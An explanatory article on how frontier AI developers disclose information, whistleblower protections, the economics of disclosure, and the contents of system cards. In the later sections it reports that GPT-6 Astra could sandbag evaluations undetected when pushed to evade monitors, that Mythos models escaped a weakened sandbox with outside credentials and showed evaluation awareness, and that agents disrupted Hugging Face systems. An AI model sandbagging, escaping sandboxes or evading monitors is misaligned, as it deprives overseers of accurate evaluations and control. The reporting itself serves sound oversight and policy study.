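# Transparency and accountability of AI developers, and whistleblowing by their engineers

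## What AI companies know that outsiders do not

The transparency and accountability of AI developers concern how much the companies that build advanced AI reveal about their systems, and who can hold them responsible for what they build. A small group of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. They are usually called frontier developers, and California law sets the threshold at a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Governments, customers and researchers judge these models largely on information from the companies themselves. The companies' own staff are best placed to notice when that information is incomplete or wrong, so whistleblowing by engineers and researchers is part of the same subject.

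### How companies build a system, and what stays inside

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights. Software adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model does well on its training examples, so no engineer writes them by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides development into six stages, from collecting data to updating a system after release. A few developers describe these stages freely, but for most advanced models, according to the report, the public and policymakers know little about how the developer built, tested and protected them.

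To train their models, developers gather text, images, audio and video from the web, commercial partners, paid workers and other AI models, and then filter the result. They know which sites they copied and what they discarded, but outsiders get only an outline, which can be coarse. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which European Union law requires, gives quantities in bands, such as more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one) and more than a billion images. It names one public dataset, Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. It lists the sites that OpenAI's own crawler visited only by type, such as "community and general-interest sites". Asked whether it had bought licences from rights holders, OpenAI ticked "other" instead of "yes" or "no", and described its partnerships in general terms.

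Training has two main phases. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips process the data for weeks or months. In post-training, developers reward the outputs they want and penalise the ones they don't, alternating this with tests until the results satisfy them. Outsiders therefore see only the finished product, while staff also see the intermediate versions and failed runs. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 in mid-2026, it did not disclose the number of weights, the architecture, the training data or the methods, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Companies can also stop disclosing information they used to publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scores AI companies yearly, found that AI21 Labs had published its training computation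 and energy use in 2024 but no longer did so a year later.

Companies publish more about testing, mostly in the system card, the document that accompanies a model and describes its tests, limits and safeguards. But Wan and colleagues found that companies seldom gave enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its test questions overlapped with its training data, which matters because a model can score well on questions it has already seen. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour roughly half as often as the previous model. That result may well be right, but readers can't rerun the tasks, which came from inside OpenAI. The overview also acknowledges that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, meaning that people are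 less able to follow what it is doing by reading the reasoning it writes out.

Developers safeguard their models by training them to refuse dangerous requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and monitoring use. Anthropic (2026) describes Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as two configurations of one model. Fable 5 has extra safeguards and is available to the public, while Mythos 5 went at first to selected partners. An ordinary customer who wants to know how the model behaves without the extra safeguards has to rely on Anthropic or on someone Anthropic has given access.

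The widest gap concerns how companies use their own models internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) examines models that do privileged work inside companies, such as AI research, engineering, generating training data and evaluating other models. If such a model had hidden faults, it could skew safety research, plant weaknesses in code or corrupt its successor's training data. Companies sometimes use systems internally for a long time before release, and may have commercial reasons never to release their best ones, as *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that users of a public product find its failures and complain, and companies often respond, whereas internal use brings no such outside pressure.

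The questions that Charnock and colleagues want developers to answer suggest what outsiders do not know. They include whether models work without human steering for seconds or for days, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tested if the model can consistently fool its monitors. Some answers are public. For example, OpenAI states that models like Astra must pass an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model acts as its developers intend, before staff may use them.

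After releasing a model, the company also has the advantage of seeing how customers use it. OpenAI says it monitors all the work Astra does with tools for customers, looking for signs of misbehaviour. Each customer sees only their own sessions. Wan and colleagues list usage and its economic effects among the subjects on which companies are most opaque, along with training data and computing power.

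### Transparency, accountability and open weights

People use the word "openness" for three different things, and a company can offer any one of them without the others. Transparency means that others can see what the company does. Accountability means that someone can demand reasons and impose consequences. Open release of weights means that others can download the model and run it.

OpenAI's statement about Astra's monitorability was transparent, but readers learned of the weakness on the day of release, and knowing about it gave them no power to delay anything. Accountability can also work out of public view. Charnock and colleagues point to California's SB 53, which requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are not public. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues,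 2025), which the state's governor requested, treats transparency as a foundation for accountability that is often insufficient without some means of verification. It also records a harsher view among scholars, who speak of "transparency washing" when disclosure replaces real change.

Open weights let outsiders experiment on a model in ways no document can replace, but outsiders cannot read from them where the data came from or which tests the developer ran. Companies whose leading models are open vary widely in transparency. Wan and colleagues gave IBM and AI21 Labs an average of 81 points out of 100, and DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba an average of 30, compared with an overall mean of about 41. Open release can also weaken accountability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a developer cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them, and users can remove safeguards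 and run the model where nobody is monitoring it. An authority's order to withdraw the model would therefore have little effect.

### Four routes by which information leaves

Most of what outsiders know about AI developers' practices comes from the developers themselves, who release information by choice, by industry custom or because the law requires it. Bommasani and colleagues treat disclosure by employees as an exception. Outsiders can also learn about these practices through their own inspections.

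Whether a company publishes what it knows depends on its incentives. Wan and colleagues scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and all five landed in the middle of the ranking. They suspect that large developers want to avoid the bottom and gain little from reaching the top.

The law can require a company to disclose information, but the company still writes the answer, so what outsiders learn depends heavily on how precisely the law words the question and on whether anyone checks the reply. OpenAI filled in the whole European form for its training-data summary, yet the summary names only one public dataset.

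Inspection depends on access, time and the freedom to report. Bommasani and colleagues would want to know how deep the access went, who paid the inspector and what the inspector may reveal. An inspection can also teach the company something. David Rein of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, needed Anthropic's permission to attack part of its internal monitoring and security systems. He spent three weeks doing so and found several new vulnerabilities, according to Charnock and colleagues.

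Only staff can inform outsiders without the company's cooperation. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues from a legal perspective that an insider could shed light on an algorithm, its actual effects and its training data even where trade secrecy blocks other disclosure. This depends on someone who has seen the problem, recognises it as one, knows whom to tell and can bear the consequences. Even then, an engineer may know one team's work thoroughly but very little about the reasons for a decision made higher up in the company, and outsiders often cannot check the account without the company's records.

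### What counts as whistleblowing

A whistleblower is a current or former worker who discloses suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the company. Most scholars use a definition that covers "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices", not only crimes. Bommasani and colleagues point out that an AI company might release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law. Many existing whistleblower protections centre on violations of law, so a worker who reports such a release may have no legal protection.

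De Maria, in *Whistleblowers and Organizational Protesters*, defines whistleblowers more narrowly, as people who act alone and suffer for it, and describes protest as the work of a group. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) mentions an open letter of July 2026 in which more than a thousand staff of leading AI companies called for slower development. By De Maria's definition, the letter was a protest, regardless of how much the signatories knew.

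What a worker can do with a concern varies mainly in who hears it:

- **Internal reporting** goes to a manager, a safety team or the board. The company can fix the problem quickly, or bury it, and outsiders learn nothing either way.
- **Reporting to an authority** reaches a body with legal powers, often in confidence. It works only if some authority has jurisdiction over the problem and the expertise to understand it.
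- **Going public** means speaking openly, usually by name, to journalists or on social media. The audience is large and nobody in it has a duty to act.
- **Leaking** is the unauthorised release of internal information, commonly by someone who stays anonymous. A leak that exposes a danger can be whistleblowing; a leak of a launch date is only a breach of confidence.
- **Resigning in protest** need not disclose anything. It shows that the worker took the matter seriously enough to give up the job, and it ends their access to further evidence.

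One person may report a concern through several channels in turn. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) uses a random sample from public lists of notable whistleblowers, with cases from 1978 to 2020 in 15 industries. Half of the whistleblowers first reported inside their organisation, but more than 80% had gone outside it by their last report. These figures probably overstate how often people take concerns outside, because the lists favour famous cases and omit complaints that a manager quietly resolved. However, Beri and Baker cite earlier research without that bias that found the same shift towards external recipients.

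### Employment at will

In the United States, an employer can usually respond to any of these acts by firing the employee without explanation. Under at-will employment, either side may end a job of indefinite length at any time, for any reason that is not illegal or for no reason. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) lists Montana as the only state without this presumption and notes that most countries allow dismissal only for cause. In California, home to many of the leading AI companies, *CA Labor Code § 2922* (Justia, 2024) allows either party to end a job with no specified term by giving notice to the other.

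*The employment-at-will doctrine* (Muhl, 2001) describes three main exceptions that courts have made to at-will employment. First, an employer may not dismiss someone in violation of the state's public policy. This exception began in California in 1959, after the Teamsters Union told an employee, Peter Petermann, to lie to a legislative committee and fired him the day after he told the truth. Second, an implied contract may bind the employer, for example when a handbook promises dismissal only for just cause and has no clear disclaimer. Third, some states read a duty of good faith into every employment relationship. In October 2000, 43 states recognised the first exception, 38 the second and 11 the third. California recognised all three.

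The public-policy exception matters most to an engineer with a safety concern, but courts have disagreed about how far it reaches. In 1981 the Illinois Supreme Court protected a worker who had told police about a colleague's possible crimes, although no statute required him to. Two years later Wisconsin's highest court held that the dismissal had to violate a policy already in the law, and that it was not enough for the worker's conduct to be praiseworthy or to benefit the public. Someone who warns that a lawful product is dangerous is probably closer to the Wisconsin case. Whistleblower statutes can add protection, but a dismissed worker still has to show why the employer acted, often using records the employer holds. If the employer gives a reason, the dispute becomes whether that reason is a pretext that conceals the real one. KJZZ reported that three safety staff whom OpenAI dismissed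 in 2026 alleged pretext, while OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information.

### Disputes about what a system is, and about whether it is safe

When staff and their employer disagree about an AI system, how much evidence can help depends on the kind of claim in dispute. In 2022, Google engineer Blake Lemoine argued that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, or able to feel, and Google rejected this. Both sides could read the same transcripts, but a model trained on human writing will talk fluently about feelings whether or not it has any, and researchers have no agreed test for telling which is true. Publishing every document about LaMDA's training would therefore not have settled the disagreement.

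With enough access, outsiders can check claims about safety or performance. A team with Astra, its predecessor, the 54,000 tasks and the grading rules could confirm or correct OpenAI's count of flags. One well-documented failure is enough to refute a claim that a system never does a certain thing, but proving a system safe is much harder. Good results before release do not reliably predict behaviour in real use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and models now distinguish tests from real use more often. OpenAI found that when testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected.

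Measurement also cannot fully settle safety disputes. Two engineers can agree on how often a model slips past its monitor and still disagree about whether the company should release it. They can determine the rate from logs, but unless a law provides otherwise, the company decides whether that rate is acceptable.

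## The case for openness and the case for secrecy

When a company decides that a known failure rate is acceptable, most of the people affected have no say in the decision and cannot see the evidence behind it. Some never learn that a system has affected them. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2018 complaint in which the American Civil Liberties Union accused Facebook of letting employers aim job advertisements only at men. Plaintiffs were hard to identify because, as the organisation's lawyer said, "You don't know, as a Facebook user, what you're not seeing." Bommasani and colleagues also point out that people can't opt out of a widely used AI system's effects on society the way a smoker can give up cigarettes.

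Competition gives companies a further reason to keep quiet about faults. A developer that publishes an unflattering test result may look worse than a rival that ran the same test and said nothing. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), a study of markets in which buyers cannot see how good an AI system is, notes that suppliers can highlight favourable benchmarks and under-report limitations and safety risks. It compares this with food labelling, where makers of less healthy products often omit the labels that makers of healthier ones tend to add voluntarily. Mandatory labels shift demand because they show bad attributes too.

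According to Bommasani and colleagues, governments need the same facts to buy AI systems sensibly, write policy and aim limited enforcement resources at the right companies. Even an opponent of regulation might accept part of this argument, since facts about what developers already do about safety can show that a new rule is unnecessary.

### Tobacco, oil and seat belts

Bommasani and colleagues support the case for openness with the history of other industries, without assuming that AI companies share those industries' motives. By the 1950s independent researchers had strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, and the tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm. In 1954 manufacturers paid for public statements stressing uncertainty while privately funding research that reinforced the link. When the United States first required a warning in 1966, the companies lobbied for a single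 line on the packet and fought stronger proposals, including a South Dakota bill for a skull and crossbones. Litigation eventually made the evidence public. In 1998 the four largest companies settled with 52 state and territory attorneys general, at an estimated cost of $200–240 billion over the next 25 years.

The oil industry also knew more than it admitted. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute linked rising carbon dioxide to higher temperatures and melting ice caps. ExxonMobil's researchers later modeled future warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, but the company publicly called such projections uncertain or speculative. In 1980 the institute published a booklet that played down climate risks, six months after a Stanford engineer warned its task force that climate change could halt world economic growth.

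These extreme cases show what concealment can do, but not how common it is. They also count against relying on disclosure alone. Tobacco companies managed to confuse people about smoking even though good evidence had been public for years, which is why Bommasani and colleagues want independent verification as well. Outsiders are at a greater disadvantage with AI in one respect, because scientists could study smokers without the tobacco companies' permission, but nobody outside a developer can study a model that only its staff use.

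Seat belts show that safety rules don't necessarily cripple an industry. Volvo introduced the modern version in 1959, and the US government required belts in all new cars from 1968, over the car industry's opposition. The rule did not make American carmakers less competitive, and the government estimates that belts have saved more than 8,900 lives a year over the past four decades. The example is weaker evidence for transparency, because the law required carmakers to install a part, not to disclose information.

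### The unraveling argument

Economists have a reason to doubt that companies need to be forced to disclose. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller whose boxes hold between 0 and 100 apples. The seller may withhold the number but may not lie about it. A sensible buyer concludes that an unlabelled box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have written "at least three". By the same logic, the buyer takes "at least six" to mean exactly six. The seller foresees this and states the true number.

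With many firms, disclosure spreads from the best firms down, a process economists call unraveling. The best firms disclose so that buyers do not take them for average. This lowers the average quality of the firms that are still silent, which gives the next best a reason to disclose, and so on until only the worst firm is silent.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a general version for a salesman and a customer, and says that such games also describe a regulated firm and its regulator. In the proof, the salesman can always reveal everything, so he never chooses a report that leaves the buyer thinking worse of the product than the full truth would. A rational buyer's estimates must also be right on average. If none is too low, none can be too high either, so the buyer ends up knowing everything that matters. On this view, a law compelling disclosure would add nothing to a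 law against lying.

The result changes once disclosure costs something. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, give an equation that covers this case. Let *c* be the cost of disclosing and *V* the value that the audience puts on a silent firm. A firm of quality *x* gets *x* − *c* if it discloses and *V* if it does not, so it discloses only when *x* is at least *V* + *c*. The audience understands this and values silent firms at the average quality of those below *V* + *c*. If quality runs evenly from 0 to 100, that average is half of *V* + *c*:

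*V* = (*V* + *c*) / 2, which gives *V* = *c*.

Firms therefore disclose only if their quality is at least 2*c*. With a cost of 15, every firm below 30 stays silent and the audience values each of them at 15. A firm of quality 40 discloses and nets 25. A firm of quality 25 would net only 10 by disclosing, so it stays silent even though the audience undervalues it. A firm of quality 5 also stays silent, and the audience overvalues it by 10 points. If the numbers measure safety, the audience can't tell a mediocre developer from a dangerous one, and the companies it most needs information from don't disclose. Once the cost reaches 50, no firm discloses.

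Bertomeu and colleagues count the effort of verification, the risk of lawsuits and the advantage given to competitors as part of the cost of disclosure. If this cost, *c*, falls from 15 to 5, the share of firms that stay silent shrinks from 30% to 10%. Bertomeu and colleagues also show that unraveling can happen despite the cost. If very bad outcomes are common enough, silence looks so alarming that firms disclose anyway. Something similar could happen in AI if customers came to believe that a silent developer might be hiding a catastrophe.

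### Where AI departs from the model

Grossman's seller makes statements that a buyer can check, such as the weight of a diamond. A buyer can't check a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer specialist in the world, because nobody has settled what "best" means. A claim about the amount of computation used in training can be checked like the diamond's weight, at least by someone with access to the records. "Our model is safe" is closer to the doctor's boast. Grossman's partial remedy is for the seller to offer a warranty against some failure that the buyer can easily observe, such as a car breaking down. That could work for an AI product that loses a customer's files. It would do little about a disaster too large for the company to pay for, or one whose victims were never its customers.

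The model also assumes that the audience knows the information exists. The buyer of apples knows that the seller has counted them, whereas outsiders often can't tell whether a developer ran a particular test. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) finds that earlier studies share a common theme, which is that unraveling fails when the audience is unsure how much evidence the sender has and the sender cannot prove that it has none. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a test that is sometimes inconclusive. A seller with a bad result stays silent, and buyers assume that the test may have been inconclusive.

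The possibility that a firm has no test results can matter as much as a substantial disclosure cost. Suppose that disclosing is free but one firm in five has no results. A formula that Bertomeu and colleagues take from earlier work then implies that firms below about 31 will stay silent, almost the same group as with a cost of 15. But because some silent firms really do have nothing to report, the audience now values silent firms at about 31 instead of 15, which roughly doubles the reward for hiding a bad result.

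Milgrom acknowledges that his proof requires a buyer who can verify the salesman's statement "I have reported everything I know." A developer can publish a very long system card without giving readers any way to verify that it has left nothing out. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can absorb only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, much as a developer might announce a launch with a handful of excellent benchmark scores, and even a rational buyer never learns the rest.

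People are less suspicious of silence than the theory requires. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran an experiment in which a sender with private information chose whether to reveal it to a receiver. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback, and senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average. Customers choosing an AI model rarely get such feedback, because they seldom find out what a developer left out.

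When a company withholds information, even a suspicious audience may be unable to tell why. Bertomeu and colleagues found more voluntary bad news in managers' earnings forecasts than models with one fixed disclosure cost allow. They attribute this to disclosure costs that vary among firms and that outsiders cannot see. So a silent developer with excellent safety results and valuable secrets may look just like one with bad results. On this evidence, companies will volunteer some information, most of it flattering. A law that requires every developer to answer the same questions helps because a company that has not run a test has to say so.

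### What secrecy protects

An AI developer may spend heavily to discover a training method that a competitor could copy from a short description. Amazon did not publish information on 33 of the 100 subjects in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. When asked why, it told Wan and colleagues that figures on computing power and model design could reveal trade secrets and help others reverse-engineer its systems. It also said that details of its training data could help someone poison that data by planting harmful material where the company would collect it. Foreign governments can also read what developers publish, and a description of how a company guards its model weights would help anyone planning to steal them.

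Secrecy may even slow a race between AI developers. Charnock and colleagues warn that if a company revealed a large shift of computing power towards its own AI research, competitors might feel compelled to speed up theirs.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that companies sometimes need to limit disclosure to protect trade secrets. But trade secrecy also withholds information from people who have no interest in competing. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* calls it a central obstacle to accountability, and says that courts too often refuse to let defendants see the source code of software that produced the evidence used to convict them. In October 2026, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, citing trade secrets. RBC-Ukraine's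 summary of that story, *Контроль замість безпеки* ("Control instead of safety"), adds that what companies regard as trade secrets often overlaps with information about risks.

Bommasani and colleagues argue that the case for secrecy depends on who already has the information. A company loses little by publishing what its competitors know, and it can give more sensitive material to a government that keeps it secure. The content also matters, because a rival would learn a good deal from a training recipe but much less from the number of times a safeguard failed or the fact that nobody tested it.

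Disclosure can also help people misuse a model by showing them where its defences are weak. Charnock and colleagues add that a misaligned model, one pursuing aims its developers did not intend, could use published details of its safeguards to evade them. In computer security, people who find a flaw customarily tell those who can fix it before publishing it. Bommasani and colleagues recommend this practice for AI and reject the idea that hiding flaws keeps a system safe. They note that a method for bypassing one model's safeguards often works on other companies' models, so a developer that keeps a flaw to itself may leave the others exposed.

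AI may be weakening this solution. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic study of how to release models that could help attackers, argues that the protective delay disappears, leaving defenders with a head start only while they have the newest model and attackers are a generation behind. That is a good reason to warn defenders early and publish the technical details late, but not to hide that a risk exists.

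Some disclosures help defenders. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) cites a report in which Anthropic described threats it had disrupted, including a domestic surveillance system monitoring roughly 25 million SIM cards in Mali. Governments and other developers can use such cases to recognise similar activity.

The legal objection is that openness could reduce what companies know, which makes it harder to answer. A developer that tests thoroughly creates a written record of every danger it finds, and someone who is later harmed can use that record to show that the company knew. A cautious lawyer might prefer that staff never run the test or never write down the result, especially if everything must become public.

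Bommasani and colleagues reply that companies with published and independently verified safety practices would face less risk of being sued, and the tobacco settlement shows how expensive concealment can become. This should reassure companies that expect good results, but it offers little to those that fear bad ones, which matter most here. Two other remedies seem more promising. A law can specify which tests a developer must run, so that it cannot choose to remain ignorant. Or an authority can accept reports in confidence, as NASA does with safety incidents for the US aviation regulator, though the public is then told less.

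Finally, disclosure may not inform anyone. A company can bury an important fact in a long document, or improve a published number without improving what it is supposed to measure. *When Life Gives You AI* describes how public "report cards" on healthcare providers influenced patients' choices but also encouraged providers to select patients by risk. An AI developer could similarly train a model to do well on the benchmarks people watch.

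Allison-Hope and Wallace suggest deciding first who will use a disclosure and for which decision. Both have an interest in the matter, since Wallace works for the Partnership on AI, whose disclosure recommendations their article discusses, and Allison-Hope has it as a client. Still, the advice is sound. A disclosure can be useful even if few people read it, because a journalist, academic or civil society group can explain it to others. Bommasani and colleagues observe that these groups are often among the first to identify a technology's harms.

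The same paper answers two more general complaints, about cost and compelled speech. Companies already produce much of the relevant information for their own use, so sharing it should cost relatively little. The US Constitution limits the government's power to compel speech, but courts are more likely to uphold a disclosure requirement that is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and not unduly burdensome. A state could therefore more safely require a company to report its number of incidents than its opinion on whether AI threatens humanity.

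### Graded disclosure

Most of these objections are to publishing a fact to everyone at once. Under graded disclosure, the public receives a summary, while outside assessors and government receive the details in confidence. Charnock and colleagues describe how this could work for models that companies use internally. The public might learn that a model writes code and generates training data, while a trusted assessor would see exactly where in the training process it works and with how much autonomy. A regulator could receive the raw figures for computing power, and everyone else a broad summary. The company could tell auditors how an internal model relates to its public ones, then tell the public after a short delay.

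In the worked example, this lowers *c*, because a fact does less commercial damage in a regulator's files than in a competitor's. It can also improve security without publication. Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers access to non-public versions of the filters that block dangerous requests, then used the weaknesses the testers found to strengthen the filters. Charnock and colleagues concede that one drawback remains, since a regulator may be alarmed by what it reads. Developers may consider this a risk, but disclosure to a regulator is also meant to alert it to problems.

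Much depends on who decides what is too sensitive to publish. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) compares several ways of reporting what assessors find inside a company. If the findings stay private, developers may be more willing to let assessors in, but outsiders cannot judge the quality of the review or press the company to fix problems. A standard rating would let readers compare developers if the assessments had similar scope and methods. Before a full report is published, the developer could have a limited time to point out errors and request redactions, while the assessors kept editorial control.

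Current practice gives companies more say than that. According to RBC-Ukraine, Anthropic told Reuters that new assessors choose their own methods and reach their own conclusions, but that it keeps the right to comment on and approve their reports. OpenAI said it does not insist on full editing but usually removes confidential information. In a report on an incident in which AI agents disrupted systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI also changed the structure, tone and emphasis. The researchers said that the main conclusions stayed the same, but outsiders can't check this because they can't compare the drafts.

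Graded disclosure also requires government officials who can understand what they receive, and an agency that holds several developers' secrets becomes an attractive target for thieves. But Bommasani and colleagues think companies could reveal much more before these trade-offs become serious, because the industry's disclosure practices are still immature.

A far more radical proposal would abandon grading. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) discusses a plan by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for the United States and China to regulate frontier AI jointly. Roughly speaking, everyone could see whatever any AI researcher could see, including training code and model designs, and anyone could run the same experiments. Each side could then object to research it considered dangerous and try to negotiate a ban. The plan depends on both countries having agreed not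 to race. Without that agreement, a developer that published its training code would be giving it to competitors who had made no commitment in return.

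## What developers publish and how complete it is

Without such an agreement, each company decides most of what it publishes, although laws now require some of it. Most of the detail is in system cards and safety frameworks. In a safety framework, a company states in advance which dangers it will test for and how it will respond to them.

### Inside a system card

*The Claude 4 System Card is a Wild Read*, a commentary from May 2025, traces the system card to a proposal by the researcher Margaret Mitchell and colleagues for a kind of nutrition label. The label was meant to cover a model's architecture, training data, performance and known limitations. Under competitive pressure, companies have since turned the system card mainly into a report on safety tests. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the chapter on data and training is about one page long, and the chapter on monitorability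 is about 28.

Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model that it released in November 2026, is also uneven. The blogger thezvi found no meaningful difference between the card's account of training and those in earlier cards, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The card therefore probably still omits the details that *Behold Mythos!* listed as missing for Mythos 5, including the number of weights and the training data.

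Anthropic reports much more about dangerous capabilities. In one exercise, teams had 16 hours to complete a demanding research task with help from Mythos 5.2. In a task on bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no team's report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new an idea was. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's threshold for helping to create novel biological or chemical weapons. thezvi agreed, but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what result would have crossed the threshold.

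Test scores can also be hard to interpret. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published software vulnerabilities, but some of them may have been in its training data. OpenAI had the same concern about Astra, which scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI then built an internal version of the test, labelled June–August 2026.

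Anthropic's most disputed verdict concerned AI research. One of its thresholds is reached when AI doubles the pace of the company's own progress, and Anthropic wrote in the card that it did not believe Mythos 5.2 had this effect. thezvi replied that the point estimate was 1.88 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and that 32 of 100 refits of the data gave a figure of two or more. The day after the release, Anthropic updated its S-1, the document that a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public, to say that it had met the threshold. It explained that the threshold applies when it observes or expects the acceleration, and that it now expected it from future models. The two statements are compatible, because the card was about a current model and the filing about later ones, but someone who read only the card would have missed the more important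 news.

Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. The model could solve most of the tasks only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

That looks like a large improvement, but Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 also expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. In a separate audit, Anthropic looked inside the model for signs that it was treating a situation as a test and letting that influence a substantive choice. It found these signs in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that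 Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Readers can't tell from the published figures how much of the fall in sandbox escapes reflects better conduct and how much reflects the model recognising that it was being tested.

Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safety filters blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1's in early testing and are just as robust. If the old filters had been stopping harmless work, the change helps customers, but a count of blocked requests can't show whether more harmful ones now get through.

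System cards contain unflattering results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that, when run as an agent without its usual extra safeguards, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Companies also correct their cards. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, Anthropic fixed several errors and listed them, including charts that named the wrong version of the model.

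Frequent releases have changed how Anthropic argues that its models are safe. Its card for Opus 5.5 came out three weeks after Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1. For Mythos 5.2, the company listed what had changed since Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, instead of making the whole argument again. That report rests on eight claims. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic found that these capabilities were stronger in Mythos 5.2, but not strong enough to invalidate the argument. thezvi likes this format but fears that a company could dismiss each small change and keep using an argument that no longer holds.

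In *GPT-5.6*, thezvi found that OpenAI's cards leave out much that Anthropic's include. For an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI measured capabilities at the highest reasoning effort and safety at the lowest. The lowest setting reflects how most people use the model, but testing safety there doesn't show how safely the model behaves when it is most capable.

### Late and missing cards

Developers sometimes release a model before publishing its card, or never publish one. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short model card about three weeks later. It told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that a card would follow once the model was generally available. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published a card in August. Before the card came out,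 Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but outsiders could not see the results. In 2026 OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 covered the "Thinking" version but not the Pro version.

OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4.1 is somewhat convincing, since a weaker model may add little to the risks that an earlier card covers. Google's is less convincing, because people were already using Gemini 2.5 Pro and calling it experimental did not make it safer for them. Both companies relied on categories they had defined themselves, "frontier" for OpenAI and "experimental" for Google.

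### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The index that Wan and colleagues compiled in 2025 lets outsiders compare 13 companies by scoring them all on the same 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 concern the resources that go into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its risks and release, and 36 concern its use and effects. Two researchers independently scored each company on every indicator. They agreed in 89.4% of cases and settled the rest by discussion. The companies then had a week to respond, and their corrections and additions raised scores by almost 10 points on average.

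The final average was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs were the top group, averaging 78. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36, and Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaged 15. IBM earned every available point for the resources behind its model, and Midjourney and Mistral earned none.

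Wan and colleagues take this spread as evidence that openness depends mainly on a company's own priorities. IBM shows that a company can answer the questions, but it put the cost of its model at $10 million, which is tiny by frontier standards. A company that has spent far more on a training method has more to lose by describing it. In the index, the companies most secretive about computing power were those whose models probably used the most.

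Companies earned 15% of the available points for the size, languages and other properties of their training data, 25% for data on how people use their models, and 26% for computing power. Ten of the 13 disclosed none of the key information on environmental impact. Twelve published results on what their models can do, but only four tested for risks before release and reported the results at launch. Wan and colleagues suggest that capability results help to sell a product, while risk results could invite lawsuits. Eight companies described how they protect their models from theft. Anthropic and Google were among them, although both had cited security as a reason for not answering other questions.

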